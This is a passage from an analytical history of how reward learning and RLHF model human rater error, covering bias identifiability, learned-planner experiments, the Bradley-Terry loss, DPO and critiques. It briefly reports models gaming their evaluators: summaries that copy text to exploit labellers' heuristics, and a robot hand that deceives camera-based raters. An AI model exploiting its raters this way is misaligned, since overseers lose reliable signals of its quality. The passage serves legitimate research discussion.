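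In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too closely mixed for a few labelled examples to separate them. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very similar to a preference and looks quite different from biases such as hindsight bias. A system might therefore sort the labelled examples correctly but make large errors everywhere else. He thinks greater intelligence would not help, because the categories are poorly defined.

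### When the assumed bias is wrong

Researchers who modelled hyperbolic discounting and limited planning made normative assumptions when they decided in advance which behaviour to count as a bias. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) looked at what happens when the assumed model of the person is wrong.

In one of their examples, a person does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict the person's actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could in principle be right every time. But if it gets small details of the plan wrong and mispredicts two days, it scores only 98%, and a researcher who selects models by accuracy will choose the one that is wrong about what the person wants.

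The error becomes obvious when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the chosen model will predict that the person ignores it and continues the boring task. An assistant that relied on this model might even find other boring tasks for the person to do.

Steinhardt and Evans considered the objection that real behaviour contains more clues. Someone preparing for an exam will study in a way that fits it, so a model that understands the goal should predict the details better. They found this reasonable, but pointed to language modelling as a warning. Linguists describe sentences as trees, and researchers had expected models with tree structure to predict text better, but models that treated a sentence as a simple sequence of words did better.

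They also thought that predicting a person's behaviour perfectly would not be enough to infer what the person values. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in many situations. We may still think that an assistant should not offer him cigarettes, but that judgement relies on what we know about addiction.

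Shah and colleagues give an example of a system that assumes the wrong bias. A graduate student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student has underestimated how long the work would take, a common error called the planning fallacy. A system that models only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and could then delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

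### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing a bias, so they trained a neural network to act as the planner, hoping it would learn whatever biases the data contained.

The network takes a map and a set of rewards, and outputs the probability of each action on every square. Its design imitates value iteration, a standard planning algorithm that works out how good each square is by repeatedly updating its value using the values of the squares around it. The network is also differentiable, so the researchers can calculate how a small change to any part of it, or to any reward, would change the predicted behaviour. This lets them adjust the network to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour when they know the rewards, or hold a trained network fixed and adjust the rewards.

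To get around the impossibility theorem, the researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and used a single network for all the maps. They called this a strong assumption, since people may have different biases in different kinds of task. It is also not enough, because a person could do the opposite of what they want on every map. The researchers therefore tried two further assumptions, one at a time.

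The first assumption was that the system knows what the demonstrator wants in some tasks. The researchers trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations that came with the true rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in another 1,000. Reddy and colleagues had similarly used practice tasks with known goals to learn how people misunderstand a game's controls.

The alternative was to assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The researchers first trained the network on 7,000 simulated examples of perfect planning. They then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together to fit all 8,000 biased demonstrations, without knowing any of the true rewards. Because the network began as a rational planner, they hoped this training would produce a slightly biased planner rather than an anti-rational one.

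The demonstrators were simulated agents on maps of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or penalty. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. One agent was optimal and five were biased:

- The naive and sophisticated agents discounted the future hyperbolically.
- The myopic agent planned only a short way ahead.
- The overconfident agent underestimated the chance of slipping, so it took short routes past dangerous squares.
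- The underconfident agent overestimated this chance and took long detours.

Each of the six also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann formula, which made twelve demonstrators in total.

### What the experiments found

Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning perfectly with the rewards it inferred and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned. For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate either optimal or Boltzmann-rational agents, then used it to infer rewards without adapting it to the real demonstrator. The table gives the average over all twelve demonstrators and some of the individual results.

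| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume only noise | Learn planner, some rewards known | Learn planner, start near optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% |
| Naive | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| Only noise | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 91.3% |
| Noisy and naive | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |

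On average, learning the planner beat the noise-only assumption by 7 to 10 percentage points, mostly by avoiding very poor results. A system that assumed optimality did badly when the demonstrator was noisy, and one that assumed noise did less well when there was no noise. The learned planners usually did about as well as the better of these two systems. They clearly outperformed both for some biases, especially when the demonstrator was a noisy hyperbolic discounter and the system was given some of the rewards.

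Knowing some of the rewards raised the average by only 3 points over the method that starts near optimal, and for some demonstrators it did worse. The researchers suggest this is because most of their simulated agents were close to optimal, which gave the other method a good starting point.

The researchers also tried training the network and the rewards together without either further assumption. This version earned 2.6% of the available reward, about as much as random guessing. Yet it predicted every demonstrator's actions better than the other versions did. On maps with the walls moved, it predicted between 62% and 73% of actions correctly, compared with 56% to 64% for the version that started near optimal. The most accurate model of behaviour had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted, as Christiano and the impossibility theorem would lead us to expect.

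However, the network was not a very good planner. With an exact planning algorithm in its place and the optimal demonstrator, the inferred rewards earned 98.1%, about 11 points more than with the network. The exact algorithm made no allowance for bias, but it also beat both learned planners on all five noise-free biased agents, earning between 87.5% and 98.9% compared with their 81% to 92%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using an approximate planner "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the bias.

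That conclusion holds for the demonstrators without noise, but the exact algorithm earned only 8.7% on the demonstrator whose only fault was noise. Its average over all twelve demonstrators was 71.9%, well below the learned planners. An exact planner that allows for noise would have been a more useful comparison, since researchers would normally use one. The experiments did not include one, so they do not show whether learning the bias would have beaten the standard method at its best.

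A system could also do well on this task just by finding the best square on the map, and most of the biased agents eventually reached that square. This helps explain why assuming optimality did so well without noise. A bias that led people to the wrong destination would be a harder test. The demonstrators were also simulated, and the researchers had a kind of record that nobody has of a real person. They had thousands of examples from each agent, each showing what the agent would do on every square of a map, and they knew the true rewards because they had written them.

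Shah and colleagues showed that a system can still learn something about biases despite the impossibility theorem, as long as it has some outside information about what people want or how well they plan. They recommended a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on known human biases.

Shah later became less hopeful about this line of work. In a December 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, he was fairly confident that learning a reward from behaviour alone and then optimising it perfectly would not work. Filan suggested that the long list of human biases might be a reason to use the Boltzmann-rational model, because it assumes so little about how people err. Shah mostly agreed. He said that a rater model needs to give every action a reasonable probability and make better actions more likely, and that the Boltzmann formula does both. He added that a learner using it would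 probably still mistake systematic biases for preferences.

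## 2017 to 2023: language-model training keeps only logistic noise

In 2015 Paul Christiano called the model of human error "the main affair". Two years later he was the first author of the paper that later RLHF work followed. Its error model takes up one formula, one bullet point and one footnote. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, from simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors could pick a clip, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them. The researchers added up the predicted reward over each clip and put the two totals into the Bradley-Terry formula. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pairs that contractors could not compare.

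The formula gives a reward at the end of a clip the same weight as one at the start. In the footnote, the researchers wrote that it would also be reasonable to infer the human's discount function. Evans and colleagues had inferred much the same thing for Alice and Beth. Discounting would probably have made little difference in two-second clips, and the later language-model papers did not need it because their reward models gave one score to a whole answer.

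### The 10% lapse

The 10% lapse rate assumes that a rater chooses at random 10% of the time, which turns the Bradley-Terry probability P into P′ = 0.9P + 0.05. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used the same adjustment. It matters most when a rater chooses the option with a much lower score. If A's score is 10 higher than B's, a click on B adds about 10 to the loss, −log(probability), under the plain formula, but only about 3 with the lapse term. The plain formula also pulls the two scores back together with almost full force, however far apart they are. With the lapse term, the pull at a gap of 10 is less than a thousandth as strong, so training in effect treats the click as an accident.

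The 10% figure was a reasonable guess. A rater who answers at random 10% of the time is wrong about 5% of the time, since half of the guesses are right. Ibarz and colleagues found that their human annotators made mistakes in 5% to 10% of cases. In simulations, mistakes at that rate did little harm in most of the nine Atari games but a lot in one, *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The annotators' judgments also differed systematically from the game scores. In *Montezuma's Revenge* they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game does not penalise, and the trained player became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the player could sometimes gain by missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. A lapse term cannot correct for these systematic differences. They may not even be errors, since the annotators may have had a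 different idea of good play.

Christiano and colleagues said the lapse term had been useful in early experiments, but how much it helped is unknown. Their published tests removed other parts of the system one at a time and kept the lapse term throughout.

### Summaries that copied

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to the language model GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, without the lapse term. Labellers hired through Scale AI read four continuations or summaries and chose the best. The researchers modelled these choices with the plain Boltzmann formula with β set to 1, often called a softmax. They did not explain why they left out the lapse term.

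Their raters often disagreed. Two of the authors chose the same option out of four about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The main text reports agreement between the authors and the hired labellers as 38% for continuing stories in a happy tone and 46% for summarizing Reddit posts. (A table in the appendix gives those two figures for pairs of labellers, and 44% and 38% for an author and a labeller.) If the labellers judged exactly as the authors did except when answering at random, they must have answered at random 40% to 65% of the time to produce agreement this low, depending on the task and on which set of figures is right. Either the labellers were extremely careless, or they were using different criteria from the authors.

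The summaries suggest that at least some labellers were looking for something else. After training on 60,000 human judgements, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They liked a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the source even more.

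Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations. One is that labellers rightly rewarded accuracy, and copying was an easy way for the model to achieve it. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each of the two datasets. The copying model's summaries were accurate in 26 and 29 cases, compared with 8 and 19 for a model that had learned from human-written summaries and tended to paraphrase badly. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying.

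The researchers did not think this could explain why labellers preferred copied text to summaries by people. They suspected that labellers were checking whether each sentence appeared in the source, as a quick check, and wrote that the model "may be exploiting the fact that labelers rely on simple heuristics". If so, the labellers had a systematic bias towards copied sentences, and the softmax formula treated that bias as part of what they valued.

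A rater model could have included a term for this shortcut, much as Evans and colleagues included one for temptation. The researchers could not have estimated the size of the term from the votes alone, but they had labelled some of the same examples themselves and could have started by comparing their choices with the labellers'. They also knew that rater error could be modelled, since they cite a 2017 translation paper by Khanh Nguyen and colleagues that simulated several kinds of it. They chose to work on the data instead. They blamed how fast they had been collecting labels, planned to collect them in batches so that they could check quality, and suggested less ambiguous questions, such as asking a labeller to describe what is wrong with a summary. They doubted that averaging over more labels would be enough.

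### Better raters, same formula

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix the mismatch that Ziegler and colleagues had reported. They gave labellers paid training and detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the weakest performers. Labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post, which brought out ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were.

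Their loss function is the logistic one that InstructGPT later used. It uses only which option the labeller preferred, not the confidence rating, and has no terms for lapses, bias or the labeller's identity. The researchers used the confidence ratings mainly to choose between finished reward models, which they tested only on labels confident enough that they expected about 80% to match their own judgement.

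The better procedures seem to have worked. On a shared set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Researchers' agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, but reached about 95% where they had talked the comparisons over. Pure noise would not disappear after a conversation, so some of the disagreement probably came from different readings of the summaries or different standards. (Some of the 95% may also be politeness.)

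Stiennon and colleagues found that a majority vote of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single labeller. They still usually collected one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs. Dropping labels from people who agreed less with others did not improve the reward model, and dropping low-confidence labels made it worse. These results give some support to treating error as noise, since a noisy label still contains a little information. But the researchers measured how well the reward model predicted labellers' choices, so they would not have detected a bias that all the labellers shared.

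*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, uses the same logistic loss, with no lapse, rater or bias term. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, selected partly by how well they agreed with the researchers on a test. To limit costs, they had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, so nobody could tell whether a second would have disagreed.

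To test how much preferences differed between contractors, the researchers divided them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the contractors they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the fifth group 69.6% of the time. The contractors' preferences evidently had a lot in common, which could reflect good judgement, shared mistakes, or both.

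Ouyang and colleagues discussed how raters might mislead the model. They noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much, even on simple questions, and suspected that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility. They proposed to fix this with different data. They also warned that the average contractor's preference may be the wrong target. When a text affects a minority group, for example, it may be better to give more weight to labellers from that group, but the loss function has no term for such weights.

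Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic gave crowdworkers much more freedom in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They mostly let the workers define "helpful" and "harmful" themselves, and collected separate comparisons for each. Their reward models followed the set-up of a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and others at Anthropic. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), a paper on how RLHF's parts can have mismatched objectives, cites that paper and InstructGPT for the standard pairwise loss, which has no lapse or rater term either.

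Bai and colleagues did test their reward models for a different kind of error, overfitting. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and then trained a language model against one while checking its scores on the other. After about 150,000 training samples the scores began to diverge, with the reward model used for training giving the higher ones. This is a good way to catch overfitting, but it would miss a bias of the crowdworkers, because both halves would contain it. Bai and colleagues seem to have known that crowdworkers are limited as judges of truth, since they said that other techniques might be better than human feedback for making models honest.

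### The same assumption in robotics

Robotics researchers had been moving towards the same account of human error. Jeon and colleagues showed in 2020 that the Boltzmann formula could describe about ten kinds of feedback, including physical corrections, spoken instructions and switching a robot off. To apply the formula, the researcher has to specify the options the person is choosing from and what each option means for the robot's behaviour.

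For example, a person can press a robot's off switch, which keeps the robot where it is from then on, or do nothing, which lets it carry on as planned. Suppose the robot is about to drive over a rug, carrying on is worth 3 less than stopping, and β is 1. The formula then gives a 95% chance that the person presses the switch. A robot that someone has switched off can therefore infer that what it was about to do was probably bad.

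The meaning of feedback can depend on what else the person could have chosen. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. People also tend to reward or punish a robot according to whether it did better or worse than they expected. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat a punishment as a choice of the behaviour the person expected over the behaviour the robot showed. Treating each reward or punishment as an absolute score would misinterpret it.

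Jeon and colleagues' framework describes people's situations in far more detail than the RLHF papers do, but it says just as little about their mistakes. Each type of feedback can have its own β, since people may be more careful when they demonstrate a task than when they shout at a robot, but the framework still treats all errors as noise. Jeon and colleagues warned that with the wrong model of the human, a robot could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

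Researchers in the two fields knew about each other's work. Christiano commented on a draft of the paper, and Stiennon and colleagues cited it later that year, but only as a reference for kinds of feedback other than comparisons.

### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It does this by writing the reward in terms of the language model itself. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the steps.

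For any reward r, the best possible language model under the standard RLHF objective, with its KL coefficient τ, is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y is an answer, π_ref is the starting model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = τ log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + τ log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Since both answers respond to the same prompt, the term with Z(x) cancels, which is fortunate because it would be very hard to compute. If π is the model in training, the probability that a rater prefers A to B becomes

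P(A over B) = σ(τ log(π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − τ log(π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x))).

Training adjusts π to make the raters' choices as likely as possible under this formula. Suppose τ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The implied gap in reward is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, so the formula predicts that raters choose A 53% of the time. For the formula to predict 73%, the gap would have to be 1, and training would have to multiply the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 22,000.

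This derivation models raters as the InstructGPT paper does, with β equal to 1 and no lapse, rater or bias term. If two raters disagree about a pair, it appears in the data once in each direction. Direct preference optimisation, however, applies the assumption about raters directly to the language model. It therefore lacks the step in ordinary RLHF where a developer can examine the reward model, or fit a new one under different assumptions, before reinforcement learning begins.

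| Paper | Choice rule | Lapse, rater or bias term | How the researchers dealt with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Logistic, two clips | 10% lapse | Split ties evenly, dropped pairs raters could not compare |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Softmax, four options | None | Removed labellers who failed test questions |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Logistic, two summaries | None | Trained and monitored labellers, dismissed the weakest |
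| Ouyang and colleagues | Logistic, all pairs from a ranking | None | Screened contractors, usually took one label per comparison |
| Bai and colleagues | Logistic, two replies | None | Let crowdworkers apply their own standards |
| *Direct Preference Optimization* | Logistic, with the reward written in terms of the language model | None | Left it to whoever collects the data |

### Label smoothing and margins

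Developers have adjusted the logistic loss in several ways, and some of the adjustments look like a rater model. Label smoothing, an option in some implementations of direct preference optimisation, comes closest. It assumes a small chance ε that each label is the wrong way round. If g is the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, the loss for a pair becomes

−(1 − ε) log σ(g) − ε log σ(−g).

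Label smoothing resembles the lapse term of 2017 but has the opposite effect. Suppose 90 out of 100 raters prefer A to B. The plain logistic formula gives a gap of ln(90/10), or 2.2. A 10% lapse rate raises the gap to 2.8, because it treats some of the ten dissenting votes as accidents, which implies a clearer preference among attentive raters. Label smoothing at ε = 0.05 lowers the gap to 1.8. Smoothing reduces confidence in every label, which can help against overfitting, but it does not identify and discount careless votes. All three methods rank A first, even if the 90 raters chose it only because it flattered them.

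Another adjustment uses the strength of a preference. *The Alignment Ceiling* mentions a 2023 paper by Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Meta whose loss takes account of the margin between the two answers. *UltraFeedback* (2023), which describes a large dataset of answers scored by an AI model, has a loss of this kind:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

The margin m is the difference between the scores that the two answers received, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For datasets that contain only rankings, m is zero. A larger margin pushes the reward model to put a larger gap between the answers' rewards. This uses the kind of information that Stiennon and colleagues collected with their nine-point scale but left out of their loss. However, the margin doesn't correct for errors in the scores. If an annotator greatly overrates a flattering answer, the margin makes the resulting error bigger.

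### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

Textbooks still teach the logistic loss. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls the Bradley-Terry model "simple and widely used" and bases its reward-model loss on it. The book mentions that people can also give each answer a score, but works with pairwise comparisons because they are among the simplest and most common forms of feedback. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* starts from the same formula. The alternative rater models researchers have proposed since 2024 mostly depart from this standard.

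Lambert's textbook gives the InstructGPT version of the loss, which corrects for the number of answers a rater ranked. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so a prompt with nine answers would otherwise count six times as much as a prompt with four. The pairs are also closely related, since each answer appears in several of them, and a reward model trained on them as separate examples will overfit. The solution is to average the loss over all the pairs from a prompt and process them together.

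Pairs can also be related because the same person ranked them. InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, or roughly 800 each. If one contractor always preferred the longer answer, that habit would affect all 800 of their rankings, and the loss would treat them as 800 independent signs that longer answers are better.

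## Why the models of human bias were not carried over

None of the main RLHF papers explains why it leaves out models of human bias. Any explanation has to rest on what the researchers wrote about their other choices, whose work they cited, and what critics said later.

### Where RLHF came from

One possible explanation is that RLHF never had models of human bias to drop. On this view, it descends from preference-based reinforcement learning, which teaches a system a task by asking a person which attempts are better and had never used models of temptation or false belief.

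The related-work section of the 2017 paper largely supports this. Christiano and colleagues list ten earlier papers on reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings. They say their algorithm takes the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and others. They mention IRL mainly as a way to learn from demonstrations, which does not directly help when people cannot demonstrate the task. The section does not mention Evans and colleagues' work on temptation and false beliefs.

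The two fields also had different aims. Evans and colleagues wanted to separate people's wishes from their mistakes. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) presents preferences as a way to avoid designing a reward function by hand, which can require a lot of knowledge about the task.

However, preference-based reinforcement learning did have models of human error. The first of the two Akrour papers that Christiano's team followed, *APRIL* (2012), left noisy rankings for later work. *Interactive Robot Education*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, then dealt with noise from experts who make mistakes or lose interest. The second paper that the team followed, *Programming by Feedback*, made the system account for the user's competence. In its model, users err only when two solutions are close in value, and less competent users err over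 a wider range of differences. This noise still has no preferred direction, but it can differ between users. The 10% lapse rate that Christiano's team used in 2017 was the same for everyone, and the language-model papers later dropped it.

The shared authorship also counts against the view that RLHF had no models of human bias to drop. Paul Christiano had argued in 2015 that the error model was the central difficulty, so he cannot have overlooked it. He and his co-authors even described their method as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a person and a robot play a game to maximise the person's reward. In their version, the person can only state preferences.

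Christiano had accepted simple error models for narrow domains, which may be why he was comfortable using one for Atari games and simulated robots. Summarising the news is a much broader task, but *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which he co-wrote, has an even simpler error model and cites none of the work on discounting, false beliefs or identifiability.

Other researchers continued to model systematic errors. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) introduced such a model for predicting people's behaviour and collaborating with them. It argued that if the Boltzmann-rational model cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, researchers cannot use it to infer the right reward from behaviour alone. The paper left reward learning to future work.

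No team removed a working model of bias from RLHF. But at least one of RLHF's founders knew that systematic error was a serious problem and went ahead without modeling it.

### Raters who do not plan

Many of the biases that IRL researchers had modelled, such as the one behind Alice's stop for donuts, affect planning. A rater who compares two finished summaries makes a single choice, and neither summary brings its benefits later than the other, so a discount rate or a planning horizon would not help explain the choice.

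Nobody gave this reason at the time, and the 2017 footnote on discounting points the other way.

The explanation also covers only some biases. B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark, simulates myopic raters who give more weight to what they saw most recently, and this kind of myopia does apply to comparisons. Temptation has a counterpart in chatbot use, where a user may prefer praise now to criticism that would help next week. The players who misunderstood gravity in Reddy and colleagues' Lunar Lander study resemble raters who misunderstand what a system did.

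### Models of bias for text

To model bias in judgements of text, a researcher has to say what the bias is and how strongly it applies to any pair of answers. The gridworld models could not do this, and psychology had no ready replacement. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, write that no single discipline works at the right level of detail. In their view, neuroscience did not yet offer usable insights, and psychology was often too broad. They also point out that B-Pref's raters are not based on research into cognitive biases or on human data.

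Yet some biases are easy to measure. A program can count the words in an answer or the sentences copied from the source, and Ziegler and colleagues did measure copying. The lack of a usable model is therefore a good explanation for leaving out biases such as being persuaded by a false argument, but a poor one for leaving out a preference for long or copied text.

Identifiability is a harder problem. Suppose f(y) is the share of sentences in summary y that come from the source, and b is the strength of raters' bias towards copying. With β = 1, a rater model with a bias term would be

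P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + b(f(A) − f(B))).

Now define a new reward, r′(y) = r(y) + b f(y). The same probability becomes

P(A over B) = σ(r′(A) − r′(B)),

which is the plain Bradley-Terry model. Both versions fit the votes equally well, whatever the value of b, so votes alone cannot show how much of the liking for copied text is a mistake.

This may have discouraged people from trying, and Christiano certainly knew the general problem. But neither the 2017 paper nor the 2019 one gives it as a reason. The problem also doesn't favour the logistic model, because leaving out the bias term means assuming that b is zero, and the votes cannot support that assumption either.

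### Computation and quick results

Christiano and colleagues set out four aims for their method: to solve tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, to let non-experts teach the system, to scale to large problems, and to use little of people's time. They did not list correcting people's mistakes as an aim.

Christiano's team took their way of asking for comparisons from a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson and others, which used Bayesian inference, hand-written features and simulated human feedback. Christiano's team doubted that this approach would extend to complex tasks. Evans and colleagues' exhaustive search would have been at least as hard to extend. Ziegler's team turned a language model with 774 million parameters into a reward model. With a logistic loss, a computer can calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect the predicted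 votes, and adjust all the parameters together.

In 2022, Lindner and El-Assady called this the main reason for using simple human models, which "make learning more tractable". They were not describing any one team's decision, but their explanation fits the aims that Christiano's team stated.

However, a bias term is also easy to train in this way. The b in the formula for copying adds one parameter to 774 million, and Shah and colleagues had trained a whole biased planner by the same kind of gradual adjustment. Evans and colleagues' method takes too much computation to use with language models, but some other models of bias do not.

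The simple method also produced results quickly. Christiano's team taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons to train GPT-2 to continue stories in a happier or more descriptive style, and raters preferred the new continuations to the original model's in 86% to 88% of cases. These results gave researchers little immediate reason to complicate the rater model.

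But the raters who judged the results came from the same pool as those who had supplied the training data. Ziegler's team called this "perilous", because a good result shows only that the model has learned what raters choose, which may not reflect what the researchers care about. Quick gains help explain why the method spread, but they were not evidence that raters' biases were harmless.

### How researchers scored reward models

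Researchers often test a reward model on votes that they held back from training. This test can favour a model that copies raters' biases.

In the earlier example of a bias towards flattery, raters pick the flattering answer 73% of the time, even though the accurate one is worth more. A reward model that has learned the bias predicts 73% of new votes correctly, while one that has learned the true values predicts only 27%, so a researcher who chooses the model that better predicts votes will keep the biased one.

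Adding a separate bias term to the true values would raise their accuracy only to 73%, the same as the simpler model's, so the test still gives a researcher no reason to add the term.

Another common test is to use the reward model to train a language model and ask people to judge its answers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out that this test also relies on human approval, so a mistake in training is likely to recur in the evaluation.

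This explanation is an inference, since no team said that its choice of test had led it to ignore bias. Some teams also used evidence other than the votes. Ziegler's team checked summaries for accuracy, and Stiennon and colleagues compared labellers' choices with their own. Routine tests could hide a bias, but that does not explain why researchers who had noticed one kept the same rater model.

### Better judges instead of better models of judges

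Researchers who noticed biased votes mostly wanted to get better votes. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, made the fullest case for this in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They cited IRL research on hyperbolic discounting and suboptimal planning as a precedent. They expected people's answers to be biased, but in ways that depended on the question. For example, someone asked to choose between A and B might answer better after hearing an argument about them.

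Their main example was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. They proposed experiments with people in every role, because language models could not yet debate well. In one informal trial, two experts, one of them lying, debated a question in theoretical computer science. The layperson present believed the liar because of a misunderstanding that the honest expert never noticed. For the next debate, the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest expert. This change did not require a model of how laypeople misunderstand computer science.

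Irving and Askell thought this freedom to intervene set their project apart from most social science, which tries to understand people as they ordinarily behave. Researchers who want "the best version of what humans want" can train their judges and remove those who still give poor data, as long as the selection does not introduce too much bias.

Irving and Askell, citing the economist Robert Sugden, also doubted that people have a tidy set of preferences hidden behind their errors. If people have no such preferences, the division into reward and planner is doubtful too. A debate could still help a judge who relies on intuition and emotion, though Irving and Askell warned that it might amplify the biases of a weak judge.

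Irving also co-wrote the GPT-2 paper that Ziegler and colleagues published seven months later, and that team made similar choices. They had at first asked labellers to rate answers from 1 to 10, but good labellers often used the scale differently from one another, and their scores drifted as the model's answers changed. The team could have tried to model how each labeller used the scale, but instead switched to asking labellers to pick the best of four answers.

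The paper described learning from direct preferences as a step towards debate and amplification, methods in which AI systems help a person with the parts of a hard question. Christiano and Irving, who had both worked on such methods in 2018, may well have seen the simple rater model as temporary. But the paper acknowledges that language models were unlikely to be ready for these methods in full, so in the meantime developers trained on the judgments of people who had no such help.

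In a post about their paper, Irving and Askell said that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists. OpenAI put much more effort into training and monitoring labellers for its 2020 summarisation paper, though it is unclear whether Irving and Askell's call influenced this. The paper's loss function still had no term for bias.

### Calls for richer rater models

Lindner and El-Assady asked for better models of raters, which they argued should be personal, contextual and dynamic. For example, a doctor may check an AI system's information more carefully than someone using a phone assistant, and a rater's energy and knowledge change over time. They listed 18 research questions, including how far a system should trust a particular person's answers. But they did not propose a model, and they expected more realistic models to make learning harder.

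A year later, Lindner (2023) wrote that overly simple human models were still holding research back. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes an interface for collecting several kinds of feedback, cites the criticism, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) names Lindner and El-Assady among the critics of the Boltzmann model. The survey also says the model has been widely used and has proved useful.

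Lindner then joined Casper and colleagues, including Anca Dragan, who had helped develop several of the earlier models of human error. They listed many ways raters go wrong. Raters get tired, hurry because they are paid per example, and may share the same mistakes. Some cannot see enough to judge correctly. In one experiment, people judged a robot hand from flat images, and it learned to move into their line of sight instead of towards the object it was supposed to grasp. In another, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

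They also show how overlooked quality can reverse a ranking. Suppose option A is always worth 1 and option B is worth 10, but raters overlook B's value 60% of the time and judge it worthless. They will then choose A in 60% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry fit puts A ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.4, even though raters value B at 4 on average.

The standard model of feedback is y = f(H, x, ε), where the feedback y is a function of one person H, the example x and random noise ε. In an appendix, Casper and colleagues replace this with roughly y = f(Hⱼ, v(x), c), where Hⱼ is one of many different people, v(x) is what that person sees of the example, and c is the context. Their version can represent false beliefs and changing moods, but it does not specify f, so a developer could not use it to train a reward model.

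For ordinary mistakes, they recommend selecting and training raters better, improving raters' working conditions and checking the quality of their work. They mention correcting for human biases as a topic for further research, and warn that modelling irrationality trades efficiency for accuracy. They cite Armstrong and Mindermann's work and Shah and colleagues' experiments on this point, so by 2023 researchers were giving the difficulty of inferring biases as a reason for caution.

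Standard practice changed little. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) still describes the usual assumption as that raters judge only what actually happened in the examples they see. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* (2026 version) discusses flattery and wordiness as problems to watch for when collecting data, but does not suggest modeling the rater.

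One reason for this emphasis may be the short schedule on which companies buy data. In Lambert's account, a smaller contract costs about $500,000, and a typical one might last six weeks, with a new batch each week. The team hopes to see its model improve by the fourth or fifth batch. This schedule lets teams revise their instructions between batches but leaves little time to study how their raters think.

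### The best-supported explanations

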